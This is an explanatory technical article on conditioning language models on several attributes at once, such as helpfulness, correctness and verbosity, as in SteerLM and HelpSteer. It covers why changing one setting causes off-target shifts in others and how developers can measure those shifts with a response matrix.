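# Correlated and entangled attributes in language models conditioned on several attributes at once

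## What does it mean to set several attributes of a language model at once?

Most chat models answer every user in roughly the same manner, which their developers' training favoured. Multi-attribute conditioning lets the user make part of that choice. Developers train a model on responses scored for several qualities, called attributes, such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity (wordiness relative to what the prompt needs). The user then supplies a setting for each attribute, as a number or a word, along with the prompt. Conditioning means giving the model these settings as input after training it to match them. Changing one attribute usually changes others too.

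Suppose a user asks a model whether cooked rice can go in the freezer, with helpfulness set to 4, correctness to 4 and verbosity to 3, on scales from 0 to 4. The model answers that it can, provided the user cools it within an hour, seals it, and later reheats it until it steams all the way through. The user then changes only verbosity, lowering it to 0, and asks again. The model answers "Yes." This answer is shorter, as requested, but it omits the advice about cooling, which is the part that prevents food poisoning. A rater who gave the first answer 4 for helpfulness might give the second a 2, even though helpfulness is still set to 4. A change in an attribute whose setting the user left alone is an off-target shift.

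### How SteerLM works

Earlier researchers had conditioned dialogue on a single trait, such as an emotion. *SteerLM* (Dong, Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA, 2023) introduced conditioning on several attributes at once for general chat models. The team proposed it as an alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers train a model against one score learned from people's preferences and users cannot adjust the result afterwards.

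Their raw material was Open Assistant, a crowd-sourced set of 48,800 conversations in which volunteers had scored each response on 13 labels. Dong and colleagues kept seven of the labels, rescaled them to whole numbers from 0 to 9, and wrote them out as a line of text:

`quality:6,toxicity:0,humor:9,creativity:0,violence:0,helpfulness:5,not_appropriate:0`

They first trained an attribute predictor, a language model that reads a prompt and a response and writes this string. The predictor writes the scores from left to right, so each score depends partly on the ones before it.

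The predictor then labelled data that nobody had rated on these attributes, including 348,600 conversations from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of preferences about helpful and harmless answers. It also relabelled Open Assistant, which evens out the difference between strict and lenient volunteers. On a benchmark judged by GPT-4, the final model scored 98.1% of ChatGPT 3.5's total with human labels on the best Open Assistant responses, and 102.7% with predicted labels.

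To condition the model on attributes, Dong and colleagues took a fresh copy of the base model and moved the attribute string between the prompt and the response. They fine-tuned the model to produce each response given the prompt and the attribute string. Bad responses stayed in the training set because their labels marked them as bad. Finally, the team sampled new responses with quality set to 9, scored them with the predictor, and fine-tuned the model again on those responses with their predicted scores. This final round added half a percentage point, and later users of the method dropped it.

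In the last step, whoever runs the model writes the string of attribute values. For their benchmark, Dong and colleagues set quality and helpfulness to 9 and all other attributes to 0.

On 100 hostile prompts, raising the toxicity setting from 0 to 9 increased the average score from an automatic toxicity classifier from 0.063 to 0.104, on a scale that runs to 1. The score moved in the right direction, but the change was small, which is hard to reconcile with the "excellent calibration" that *Funny or Persuasive, but Not Both* (2026) credits to SteerLM. The humour test was a pair of prompts. When asked for a joke, the model told one with humour at 9, but replied that it didn't know any at 6 or below. This is only one prompt, but it looks like an off-target shift in practice, because lowering humour also stopped the model from fulfilling the request.

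For *HelpSteer*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023) had about 200 annotators rate 37,120 responses from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, then trained a SteerLM model on the resulting data. Raising the verbosity setting increased the mean response length from 422 to 1,125 characters, and raising the complexity setting increased the reading level from grade 8.5 to grade 9.1. They report only the steered attribute for each test, so the results show that the verbosity setting works but not whether it also changes the other four attributes.

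There is also a gap in the training. The model learns to imitate responses that carry a given string, and nothing checks that a new response earns the scores in its string. NVIDIA's *SteerLM 2.0*, the documentation of a successor method, gives closing this gap as the purpose of the new version. It starts from Bayes' rule:

P(response | settings, prompt) ∝ P(settings | prompt, response) × P(response | prompt)

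The first factor on the right is the predictor's probability that a response has the requested scores. The second is the probability that an ordinary fine-tuned model writes that response. During training, developers sample several responses to each prompt, weight each by this product (divided by the probability with which the sampling model wrote it), and train the model to favour the responses with the most weight. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) tried this in *HelpSteer2* with ten samples for each of 20,000 prompts, and the score on MT Bench, a test of multi-turn helpfulness, rose from 8.17 to 8.28. But they trained and tested at one combination of settings, chosen to give good answers, so their benchmarks don't measure whether the model follows other combinations more closely.

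### Reward models, levels and weights

SteerLM's attribute predictor is a reward model, a model that developers train on human ratings or preferences to score responses. Reward models commonly learn from pairs in which annotators have chosen the better of two responses to the same prompt. Training raises σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), where r is the model's score and σ converts the difference into a probability. Only the difference counts, so adding a constant to every score for one prompt doesn't affect training. As Wang and colleagues point out, a response that scores 4 on one prompt may therefore be worse than one that scores 2 on another. Their HelpSteer2 reward model instead converts the base model's internal representation at the end of the response into five numbers, each fitted to the human rating for one attribute. These scores mean the same on every prompt, which a setting such as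 "verbosity 2" requires.

Wang and colleagues also argue that a separate verbosity output helps a reward model tell wordiness from quality. The idea is reasonable, and they use it to explain why their 70-billion-parameter model scored 88.8% on RewardBench, which tests whether reward models prefer the better response. But the same base model scored only 66.1% after training on the older HelpSteer ratings, which cover the same five attributes, so the new data must account for much of the result.

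Developers still have to combine several scores into one before they can train against them. For their RLHF experiments, Wang and colleagues used 0.65 × helpfulness + 0.8 × correctness + 0.45 × coherence, and left out complexity and verbosity. They chose these coefficients once for all users, whereas weight conditioning lets the user choose them.

A setting can specify either a score or a weight for each attribute. In level conditioning, which SteerLM uses, it is the score the response should have. In weight conditioning, it is how much the attribute should count in the combined reward. For example, Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, put the weights into the prompt as a sentence, "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful", and train the model to maximise 0.8 × harmlessness + 0.2 × helpfulness.

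A low number for helpfulness has opposite effects when it is a weight and when it is a requested level. Suppose, with made-up scores, that a model can write response A, which scores 4 on both harmlessness and helpfulness, or response B, which scores 4 on harmlessness and 1 on helpfulness. With weights of 80% on harmlessness and 20% on helpfulness, A's weighted score is 4.0 and B's is 3.4, so the low weight still produces the helpful answer. A user who sets the helpfulness level to 1 is requesting B.

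Weights in Lee and colleagues' scheme sum to 1, so a user can't raise one without lowering another, whatever the attributes are. Levels have no such rule, so a user can request a combination that no response could satisfy. Weighting an attribute also means treating either more or less of it as better, and for verbosity someone has to decide which. With levels, a user can request a middle amount. Directional preference alignment, a 2024 method with a verbosity axis, is weight-based.

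Attribute levels are also ambiguous, because the meaning of a number depends on which responses annotators rated. The HelpSteer team set verbosity to 4 by default in their 2023 model. Seven months later they lowered the default to 2, because the newly rated responses were about three times as long as the earlier ones and a setting of 2 now gave better answers.

The literature doesn't always distinguish reward weights from target values. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) lists Rewards-in-Context among the methods that show the model the user's reward weights, while Lee and colleagues describe it as writing a target value for each reward. Both descriptions are partly right, because the method converts the user's weights into target scores and shows the model those scores.

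### Correlated, entangled and orthogonal

Verbosity and helpfulness are correlated in a given set of responses if the wordier responses tend to score higher on helpfulness, or tend to score lower. This correlation can be measured without changing any of the model's settings.

Suppose we hold a conditioned model's helpfulness setting at 4 and run the same large set of prompts twice, first with verbosity set to 1 and then with it set to 2. We then compare the average helpfulness and verbosity scores of the outputs from the two runs. If average helpfulness changes along with verbosity, the two attributes are entangled; if it stays the same, the verbosity setting changed verbosity alone.

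Entanglement, unlike correlation, can run in only one direction. Changing the verbosity setting might also change helpfulness, even if changing the helpfulness setting doesn't affect verbosity. Correlation in the training data doesn't guarantee entanglement either, because a model could in principle learn to write helpful answers at every length even if its training data contained few helpful answers of some lengths.

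Users hope for orthogonal attributes, where each setting's arrow runs parallel to its own axis. Two other uses of the word cause confusion. Statisticians often use it for scores with no correlation. Researchers who steer a model by altering its internal activations, the numbers that pass between its layers, use it for directions at right angles inside the model. *ORBIT* (2026) takes this approach, using orthogonal subspaces to raise helpfulness and coherence and lower verbosity on the HelpSteer data without retraining. Right angles inside the model don't ensure that the arrows in the output are parallel to their axes, since later layers can mix the signals again. For this or a similar reason, *ORBIT* includes a check on the outputs, which measures the improvement on whichever attribute improved least.

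### Where a link can lie

Two attributes may vary together because of the ratings, the trained model's behaviour, or what the attributes mean. A remedy for one of these causes can leave the others unaffected.

The correlation between correctness and helpfulness ratings rose from 0.85 in HelpSteer to 0.94 in HelpSteer2, while the correlation between coherence and helpfulness fell from 0.63 to 0.50. The two datasets used the same five attributes and mostly the same guidelines. But stronger models wrote HelpSteer2's responses, and nearly all of them were coherent, so coherence no longer helped much to distinguish good responses from bad ones. A correlation between rated attributes therefore depends on which responses were collected and who rated them.

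Entanglement is a link between attributes in the model's behaviour. Researchers can find it only by experimenting with the settings, not by reading a table of ratings. The joke that disappeared when humour fell to 6 appears to be an example, though the evidence is a single prompt.

Links in meaning are harder to remove. HelpSteer's guidelines count repetition against coherence but allow a top verbosity score for length that comes from repetition, so an annotator who follows them must mark a repetitive response as both more verbose and less coherent. Similarly, cutting a necessary detail lowers both verbosity and correctness, because the guidelines reserve the top correctness score for responses with "no necessary details missing". Better training can't remove these links, though a developer could rewrite the definitions. In Schwartz's theory of human values, the values themselves are linked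 in roughly this way, so neighbouring values should rise together and opposed ones should trade off.

### Conditioning in 2025 and 2026

NVIDIA's guide to its *NeMo-Aligner* toolkit still listed SteerLM as a supported method in early 2025, but NVIDIA stopped actively maintaining the toolkit on 15 May 2025 and directed users to another one.

The idea has outlasted the software, and researchers now mostly express it as weights on the attributes. *Preference Orchestrator* (2025) defines the general case as a response that depends on the prompt and the user's weights, with no retraining between users. *One Model for All* (2026) aims to do this with a single training run. Lee and colleagues found that the choice of weights to train on matters a good deal. Training mostly on balanced weights was enough for harmlessness and helpfulness, but for humour and helpfulness it collapsed the range of trade-offs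 the model could offer. Training near the extremes restored that range. Their method keeps shifting training towards the weights on which the model currently performs worst.

Other methods put the weights into the model's internal layers instead of the prompt. *Steerable by Design* (2026) starts conditioning the model in pretraining, and uses features that a sparse autoencoder (a tool for splitting a model's activations into separate components) extracts from the text instead of human-rated attributes. Its fine-tuning data includes answers steered in random directions, partly so that the model learns to follow the steering signal when the conversation alone would suggest a different answer.

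Ordinary developers are most likely to set an attribute by choosing a single word. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5 for developers* (2025) announced a verbosity setting with the values low, medium and high, and an OpenAI help page lists it for the later GPT-5.2 models as well. An explicit instruction in the prompt overrides the setting, so a request for five paragraphs should produce five paragraphs at any verbosity. OpenAI doesn't describe how it trained the models to follow the setting, so the method may or may not resemble SteerLM's.

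From the outside, the setting behaves like level conditioning, and OpenAI's own demonstration shows that it changes more than length. OpenAI asked the model the same question, why the sky is blue, at all three values. The high answer is the longest and the only one to mention polarised light and the skies of Mars. The formula for how strongly air scatters each colour appears only in the medium answer.

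## Why does changing one setting change other behaviour?

OpenAI's three answers about the sky differ in content as well as length, and the company doesn't explain why. This can happen in at least four ways. The model may fill in qualities the user didn't specify. It may have trained on too few examples of the requested combination, or on incorrect labels. Or its training may have rewarded a weighted sum of scores that tend to rise together. All four depend on correlated attributes, but they apply to different kinds of conditioning.

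The worked examples in this section use made-up numbers. Take a training set in which annotators have marked each response as high or low on helpfulness and on verbosity:

| | Low verbosity | High verbosity |
|---|---|---|
| **Low helpfulness** | 45% | 5% |
| **High helpfulness** | 5% | 45% |

The correlation between the two attributes is 0.8. If they were independent, each cell would hold 25% of the responses.

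### Settings left blank

Suppose 90% of the high-helpfulness responses in the training data are wordy, compared with 10% of the low-helpfulness ones. If a user sets helpfulness but not verbosity, a model that reproduces its training data will give wordy answers at the same rates. Changing the helpfulness setting from high to low therefore reduces the share of wordy answers by 80 percentage points.

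Gaudi, Sreekumar and Boddeti (2025), in *CoInD*, derive the general rule for a model with attributes A and B when the user sets only A:

P(output | A) = Σ P(output | A, B) × P_train(B | A), summed over the values of B

The last factor is the share of training examples with the requested value of A that have each value of B. Ordinary training teaches the model to reproduce this share, along with the other patterns in the data.

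Gaudi and colleagues tested this on diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise. They used images of handwritten digits in ten colours, and in one training set some digit-colour pairs were more common than others. When they then asked the standard model for a 4 without naming a colour, the colours it produced had an entropy (a measure of variety) of 1.71 bits, about the same as an even choice among three colours. An even choice among all ten would give 3.32 bits.

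The problem also affects methods that learn each attribute's effect separately and then combine them. When Gaudi and colleagues combined a digit and a colour this way, the images matched the request 98% of the time after training on evenly spread digit-colour pairs, but 86% of the time after training on uneven ones.

The clearest evidence for language models comes from *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025). The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on short maths problems whose answers were all in Spanish and all in capital letters, so the two attributes were perfectly correlated. The model then answered unrelated questions in Spanish capitals too. When they repeated the training with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" before every example and tested the model without it, the model answered in English, but still often in capitals. When they used an instruction about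 capitals instead, it answered in Spanish with almost no capitalisation.

Naming a trait in the training prompt can keep it from becoming part of the model's general behaviour, and an attribute label in SteerLM may do the same. Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the Spanish less surprising, so training has less to change in the model as a whole. The separation was imperfect, since naming Spanish also weakened the capitalisation in GPT-4.1, though not in the smaller Qwen2.5-7B. The task was also easier than most conditioning, because without the instruction the model only had to return to English, its default.

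The 90% figure applies to level conditioning when a setting is missing, and to any quality that has no setting. SteerLM's string lists all its labels, so users rarely leave one blank. But the string has no label for tone, formatting or the use of examples, and these can change with whichever labels they accompanied in training. A product with only a verbosity control leaves far more unspecified, including helpfulness.

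### Rare combinations

Now suppose the user sets both attributes, to high helpfulness and low verbosity. Only 5% of the training responses have that combination, which is 500 examples in a set of 10,000, compared with 2,500 if the attributes were independent. More attributes make the shortage worse. HelpSteer's five attributes with five levels each allow 3,125 combinations. Its 37,120 responses would provide about 12 examples of each if they were evenly spread, but because the ratings are correlated, many combinations have fewer.

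A shortage of examples makes the model's behaviour less predictable, but doesn't alone determine the direction of its errors. If two settings with correlation r each have a linear effect on the output, a standard regression result is that the variance of each estimated effect is 1/(1 − r²) times what it would be without the correlation. At r = 0.8 that is about 2.8, so a developer would need about 2.8 times as many examples to learn each effect equally well. An off-target shift appears if the model's output for a rare combination of settings shifts towards its output for common ones, for instance if it gives a long answer because nearly all the helpful answers in training were long.

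How much this matters depends on whether a combination is rare or missing from the training data. When Gaudi and colleagues specified digit and colour together, the model produced the right pair 99.98% of the time, whether the training data covered the pairs evenly or unevenly. When some pairs were left out of training, it got only 33% of those pairs right. With photographs of celebrities, a standard model trained without any smiling men produced one in only 2.5% of attempts. A correlation of 0.8 may therefore do little damage in this way if the rare combinations still have plenty of examples.

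In experiments on text, models also do worse on combinations missing from their training data, though the drop is usually smaller. Zhong, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking and Improving Compositional Generalization of Multi-aspect Controllable Text Generation*, trained models on some combinations of attributes, such as sentiment and topic, and tested them on the rest. One of their models was CTRL, which reads attribute labels placed before the text, much as SteerLM does. When they held out one combination at a time, CTRL's average accuracy was 78.9% on the combinations it had seen and 75.1% on the one it hadn't. When they trained it on the fewest combinations that covered every attribute, the figures were 77.9% and 65.9%.

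*Seen to Unseen* (2023) reports that in dialogue, CTRL's accuracy on unseen combinations dropped by about 4 points for emotion and nearly 10 for dialogue act (the function of an utterance, such as asking a question). On dialogue act, CTRL was more accurate than ordinary fine-tuning for seen combinations but less accurate for unseen ones. This suggests that it had partly learned the combinations instead of the separate labels.

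These accuracy figures don't show whether the errors lean towards the common combinations, but in *Multi-Aspect Controllable Text Generation with Disentangled Counterfactual Augmentation*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024) give some evidence that they do. They made 70% of the news stories in their training data negative and 30% positive, then used nine methods to generate text with particular topics and sentiments. Most methods got worse at positive stories, while some got better at negative ones. The average score of PriorControl, the strongest existing method they tested, fell from 92.2% with balanced data to 86.2%. However, every topic had the same 70/30 split, so topic and sentiment weren't correlated in the news data, and the experiment shows the effect of rarity more than the effect of correlation.

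Missing combinations don't always cause trouble. *PCFG-based Natural Language Interface Improves Generalization for Controlled Text Generation* (2022) trained models to follow commands about topic and length, but never paired a length command with one of the topics. A model that read the commands as ordinary language had little difficulty controlling length on that topic at test time, while a method called FUDGE did badly. This is encouraging for verbosity settings, but the training data did include stories on the held-out topic, presumably of various lengths, and lacked only the length labels for them. Similarly, an image study, *On Disentangled Representations Learned From Correlated Data* (2020), found that models trained without labels failed to represent correlated factors separately but could still handle combinations absent from their training data.

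Some combinations of attribute values are missing from the training data because no response could satisfy them. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Control of LLMs for Diverse User Preferences*, give the example of summarising *Romeo and Juliet* with helpfulness 10 and verbosity 1. They argue that a very short summary may never be that helpful, and that SteerLM's response to an impossible request is uncontrolled. This is an argument, not a test of SteerLM, but it does identify a limit on collecting more data, which can supply examples of rare combinations but not of impossible ones.

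Rare and missing combinations mainly affect level conditioning, because the model learns from examples of each requested combination. In weight conditioning, a reward model can score any response the model writes, so training doesn't need labelled examples of every combination. A method that trains on only a few sets of weights could still perform poorly on others.

### Errors in the labels

Even when both settings are filled in and there are plenty of examples, the labels may be wrong. Suppose annotators of the earlier set of 10,000 responses get each mark wrong 10% of the time, independently of everything else. They mark about 1,220 responses "high helpfulness, low verbosity", but only 405 of those fit that description. Another 405 are helpful but wordy, 405 are short but unhelpful, and 5 are both wordy and unhelpful. Although the error rate is modest, the wrongly labelled responses outnumber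 the correct ones because most of them come from two cells that are much larger than the correct cell.

A model that imitates these examples will give wordy answers to 34% of requests for high helpfulness and low verbosity, but to only 2% of requests for low helpfulness and low verbosity. Raising the helpfulness setting therefore makes wordy answers much more common, even though the verbosity setting stays low.

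For numerical ratings, it is possible to calculate the leak exactly. Let t be the pair of true scores for a response, measured from their averages, and let a be the pair of labels. Assume that:

- the true scores follow a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution, each with variance 1, and have correlation 0.8
- each label equals the true score plus Gaussian noise with variance 0.5
- the noise is independent of the true scores and of the noise in the other label.

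Write S for the covariance matrix of the true scores, which has 1s on the diagonal and 0.8s elsewhere, and I for the identity matrix. For Gaussian variables, the expected true scores given the labels are

E[t | a] = Cov(t, a) × Cov(a)⁻¹ × a

Because the noise is independent of t, Cov(t, a) is just S. The noise adds 0.5 to the variance of each label without affecting their covariance, so Cov(a) is S + 0.5I. This gives

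E[t | a] = S(S + 0.5I)⁻¹ a

With these numbers, the matrix that multiplies a is:

| | Label 1 rises by 1 | Label 2 rises by 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **Change in true attribute 1** | 0.53 | 0.25 |
| **Change in true attribute 2** | 0.25 | 0.53 |

A user who raises the first setting by one unit and leaves the second alone gets about half the change they requested, plus an off-target shift nearly half as large as the intended one. This assumes the model has learned the labelled data perfectly. More data with the same amount of noise wouldn't help, since the model would only learn the same wrong relationship more precisely.

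For correlation r and noise variance n, the off-target entry is r × n / ((1 + n)² − r²), which is zero if either r or n is zero. Without noise, the matrix becomes the identity, so even strongly correlated attributes would move separately, as long as the correlation is below 1.

The calculation also explains how a leak can run mostly in one direction. If the labels have different noise variances n₁ and n₂, raising label 1 by one unit moves attribute 2 by

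r × n₂ / ((1 + n₁)(1 + n₂) − r²)

The numerator contains the noise in label 2, not label 1. Suppose annotators judge verbosity perfectly but their helpfulness ratings have noise variance 0.5. At a correlation of 0.8, raising the verbosity label by one unit raises true helpfulness by 0.47, but changing the helpfulness label doesn't affect verbosity. This asymmetry may be common, because it is easier to judge whether an answer is wordy than whether it is helpful.

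Research on image generators supports the first step of this account. *DELTA* (2025) shows that conditioning on an unreliable label produces a mixture of what the model would do for each possible true label, weighted by how likely each true label is given the unreliable one. *Label-Noise Robust Diffusion Models* (2024) had already proved a linear relationship of this kind. Both papers study image classes, so applying the result to several correlated ratings of text is an inference.

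The result in *DELTA* holds only if the label reveals nothing more about the output once the true label is known. Annotators break this condition if, for example, they rate long answers as more helpful than they are. Errors in the two labels may also be correlated, because an annotator who likes a response may score it too highly on every attribute. In the Gaussian example, if the errors have the same 0.8 correlation as the true scores, the leak vanishes. If their correlation is higher, the leak changes sign, and raising one setting lowers the other attribute. The amount of noise alone is therefore not enough to infer the direction of a leak.

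Labels written by a predictor, as in SteerLM, have a different kind of error. Suppose the predicted scores are right on average, so that responses with a predicted helpfulness of 3 and verbosity of 1 have true scores that average 3 and 1. Then changing one label does not leak into the expected true score for the other attribute, however uncertain the individual predictions are. In theory, relabelling can therefore prevent leaks as well as even out differences between strict and lenient annotators.

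Predictors trained on correlated attributes may not be right on average for unusual combinations of those attributes. In *Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts* (2021), classifiers trained on photographs in which being male and smiling had a correlation of 0.8 were less accurate on test photographs where the correlation was absent or reversed. An attribute predictor with the same weakness would mislabel short, helpful answers, which are the examples a verbosity setting most needs.

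### Rewards that rise together

In weight conditioning, adjusting one weight can change several attributes even if the rewards contain no errors, because a response that scores well on one attribute often scores well on another.

Developers commonly train a model to earn reward while penalising it for moving too far from the original model, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. To calculate this, they divide the new probability of each response that the new model writes by its original probability, then average the logarithms of these ratios. The divergence is zero if the model hasn't changed. If every response that the new model writes is twice as likely as before, the divergence is log 2, or about 0.69.

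For a given prompt, the best balance between the weighted rewards and the penalty is a model whose probability of writing response y is

p(y) ∝ p₀(y) × exp((w₁r₁(y) + w₂r₂(y)) / b)

Here p₀ is the original model, r₁ and r₂ are the rewards, w₁ and w₂ are the user's weights, and b is the strength of the penalty. Now raise w₁ slightly. Responses that score above average on attribute 1 become more likely and the rest become less likely, because the rate of change of p(y) is

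p(y) × (r₁(y) − mean r₁) / b

To find the effect on attribute 2, multiply this rate by r₂(y) and add up over all responses:

change in mean r₂ per unit of w₁ = mean of [r₂ × (r₁ − mean r₁)] / b = Cov(r₁, r₂) / b

The same formula works for any attributes, however many there are. With variances of 1, a correlation of 0.8 and b = 1, adding 0.1 to the weight on attribute 1 raises attribute 1's average score by about 0.1 and attribute 2's by about 0.08. This leak into attribute 2 remains even when the scores are perfectly accurate, unlike the leak from noisy labels.

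The covariance in this formula is calculated over the responses that the current model might write to the same prompt. Correlations across a whole dataset can be quite different. For example, if responses to easy prompts score highly on every attribute, the attributes may be correlated across the dataset even if they are uncorrelated among the responses to each prompt.

Covariance is symmetric, so a small increase in the helpfulness weight should change verbosity by exactly as much as an equal increase in the verbosity weight changes helpfulness. Researchers could test this, and a clear asymmetry would suggest that the model hadn't reached the ideal balance or that something else was contributing to the shift.

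If the weights must sum to 1, as in Lee and colleagues' scheme, the effect is much smaller. In the same example, moving 0.1 of weight from attribute 2 to attribute 1 raises the first score by 0.02 and lowers the second by 0.02. The two changes in weight mostly cancel out because both rewards favour many of the same responses. A user who doesn't know this may conclude that the control barely works.

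Directional preference alignment, the method that Wang, Lin and colleagues propose, also allows negative weights, such as 0.8 for helpfulness and −0.6 for verbosity. With the made-up covariances used here, those weights would raise helpfulness by 0.32 and verbosity by 0.04, whereas a weight of 1 on helpfulness alone would raise them by 1 and 0.8. This combination avoids nearly all of the increase in verbosity but loses about two thirds of the gain in helpfulness.

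Holding the second attribute still has a price in KL divergence. Suppose that, among the original model's responses to a prompt, the two rewards follow a Gaussian distribution with variances of 1 and correlation r. Reweighting the responses then moves the averages without changing the variances or the correlation. For a pair of shifts d, the divergence is

KL = ½ dᵀS⁻¹d

If attribute 1 rises by one unit and attribute 2 is free to change, the penalty is smallest, at ½, when attribute 2 rises by r. If attribute 2 must stay fixed, the penalty is ½ × 1/(1 − r²), which is 1/(1 − r²) times as large. The same factor measures the loss of precision from correlated training settings.

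| Correlation between the rewards | Cost of a pure move, relative to a free one |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.3 |
| 0.8 | 2.8 |
| 0.9 | 5.3 |
| 0.98 | 25 |

In each round of training, Wang, Lin and colleagues' method generates several responses, keeps the one with the highest weighted reward, and trains the model on it. To raise attribute 1 by one standard deviation this way, a developer needs to generate about four responses if attribute 2 can change too. Keeping attribute 2 fixed takes about 13 responses when the correlation between the attributes is 0.8, and over a million when it is 0.98, because the model then hardly ever writes a response that is higher in attribute 1 alone.

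These formulas describe a model that balances the attributes ideally for every set of weights. A real model learns from a limited number of weights and samples, so it may fall short of this. The covariance result is exact for very small changes, but the figures in the table depend on the Gaussian approximation, which becomes unreliable for large changes or for ratings that can't go above 4. Neither result covers SteerLM, which doesn't maximise a weighted reward.

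A similar problem arises when developers combine separate models, one for each attribute, by adding the log-probabilities they assign to the next word. *Palette of Language Models* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of combining a model that writes formally with one that writes in a child's tone. The two attributes overlap in meaning, because a child's tone is also informal, so adding the second model weakens the formality that the first should supply.

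### Shifts that training correlations don't explain

If correlated data fully explained the shift, removing the correlation should remove the shift. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, tested a version of this idea by steering models through their internal activations. They generated sentences with known voice, tense, sentiment and subject area, then varied how often two of these properties occurred together, for example by including more positive sentences about science. They trained sparse autoencoders on this data to find a separate internal feature for each property.

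Most features appeared cleanly separated, because each helped predict only one property of the text. But when the researchers strengthened a feature, other properties often changed too, and reducing the correlation in the data didn't reliably reduce these side effects. With one common type of autoencoder and the small model Pythia-70M, the average ratio of the intended change to all unintended changes combined was 0.29 at a correlation of 0.1 and 0.31 at a correlation of 0.9. With another type, lowering the correlation improved the ratio in Pythia-70M but worsened it in the larger Gemma-2-2B.

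The individual features each changed more than one property, and interactions between them added little. Strengthening two features together had almost exactly the effect that Mueller and colleagues predicted by adding the features' separate effects.

The experiment doesn't rule out correlated data as a cause of entanglement in conditioned models. Mueller and colleagues varied only the data for the autoencoders and left the language models unchanged, so any links those models had learned in pretraining were still there. Similarly, when a developer balances the attributes in a fine-tuning set, the base model may already associate helpful answers with long ones.

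## How can an unintended shift be measured?

Developers can't tell from the training data alone what a setting will do, so they have to change it and score the output. The results fill a response matrix, a table showing how much a one-step change in each setting shifts each measured attribute.

### Filling in the matrix

Suppose a developer is checking a model with settings from 0 to 4 for helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. The procedure is:

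1. Choose several hundred prompts like the ones users send, and keep them the same throughout.
2. Set all three attributes to 2, generate a few responses to each prompt, and score every response on all three attributes.
3. Raise helpfulness to 3, leave the other settings at 2, and generate and score new responses.
4. For each prompt, subtract the old average scores from the new ones, then average these differences over all the prompts. This gives the first column of the matrix.
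5. Return helpfulness to 2 and repeat the last two steps for correctness, then for verbosity.

With made-up results, the matrix might look like this:

| | Helpfulness setting +1 | Correctness setting +1 | Verbosity setting +1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Change in helpfulness** | +0.5 | +0.2 (50%) | +0.2 (25%) |
| **Change in correctness** | +0.3 (60%) | +0.4 | 0.0 (0%) |
| **Change in verbosity** | +0.3 (60%) | +0.1 (25%) | +0.8 |

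The percentages divide each off-target shift by the on-target shift in the same column. The correctness and verbosity settings both raise helpfulness by 0.2, but the correctness setting raises correctness only half as much as the verbosity setting raises verbosity. If the effects are linear, raising correctness by a full point also raises helpfulness by 0.5 points, compared with 0.25 points when verbosity rises by a full point. The raw shifts are still worth reporting, because noise can produce a huge percentage when the on-target shift is close to zero.

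The number of prompts determines how small a shift the developer can detect. If the change in helpfulness has a standard deviation of 1 point from prompt to prompt, the average over 400 prompts has a standard error of 0.05 points. The developer can then distinguish a shift from chance only if it is about 0.1 points or larger.

The matrix also depends on the starting point. In the example about freezing rice, lowering verbosity from 3 to 0 removed the safety advice, but lowering it from 3 to 2 might have removed only some repetition. A developer who tests a single step from one baseline would miss this, so it's worth repeating the test from several baselines, including the extreme settings users are likely to choose.

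### Averages that hide large shifts

In the made-up matrix, the verbosity setting has no average effect on correctness, but it could still affect individual prompts. Suppose half the prompts ask for explanations, and longer answers supply missing details that raise correctness by 0.5. The other half ask about obscure facts, and the model fills the extra space with false claims that lower correctness by 0.5. The average shift is zero, even though correctness changed by 0.5 on every prompt.

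Averaging the sizes of the changes, ignoring sign, would reveal these shifts but would also count noise. If the change on each prompt is pure chance with a standard deviation of 1, its average size is still about 0.8. The developer can allow for this by running the baseline twice and measuring how much the scores differ when no setting has changed. Alternatively, the developer can report the shift separately for each type of prompt, as long as they choose the types before seeing the results.

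Averaging over attributes creates the same problem. *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026) defines "spillover" as the probability that a judge sees more of an untargeted value in the steered response than in the ordinary one, averaged over all untargeted values. A spillover of 50% is supposed to mean no unintended change. However, if steering raises the probability to 90% for a neighbouring value and lowers it to 10% for an opposed one, the average is also 50%. Schwartz's theory predicts roughly this pattern, which the average could miss entirely.

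The paper's overall score subtracts spillover from the target value's probability, so a method can improve its score by suppressing every other value. Other metrics for human values, such as the Value Alignment Tax, summarise shifts differently.

*Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) measures the standard deviation of one trait's score as a second trait changes. Upward and downward shifts can't cancel out in this measure, but it doesn't give their direction. The paper also reports the range over which the first trait can move, which is necessary because a model that didn't respond to any of its settings would appear perfectly stable.

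### Experiments that change the settings

The fullest response matrix so far comes from activation steering, not conditioning. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) steered three models towards about 50 behaviours each, such as thoroughness and concision. They steered towards each behaviour at five strengths and generated four responses to each of 96 prompts at every strength. A separate language model scored each response from 1 to 4 on each of 67 behaviours. For each prompt, they fitted a line relating the score to the steering strength, then averaged the slopes across prompts to get one entry in the matrix. This took about 128,000 responses per model.

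Between a third and a half of the off-target entries were statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. The median significant shift was 0.20 to 0.25 points across the full range of steering strengths, while random steering directions changed scores by only about 0.007. When Ong and colleagues rebuilt the matrix from two separate sets of prompts, the two versions correlated at 0.73 to 0.86. But blind human ratings reproduced the judge's ordering for only four of 15 main behaviours, so the matrix describes what the judge detects more reliably than what people would notice.

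For conditioned models, the closest experiment is a sensitivity test by Alhafni, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024), in *Personalized Text Generation with Fine-Grained Linguistic Control*. They trained models on blog posts and reviews by 251 authors and described each author's style with attributes such as word count, readability and the number of nouns. They divided each attribute into up to ten bins and put the bin labels before the text. In the test, they changed the bin for one attribute, kept the others the same, and had the model continue the text from its first sentence. They repeated this for different attributes and bins, generating 14,206 texts.

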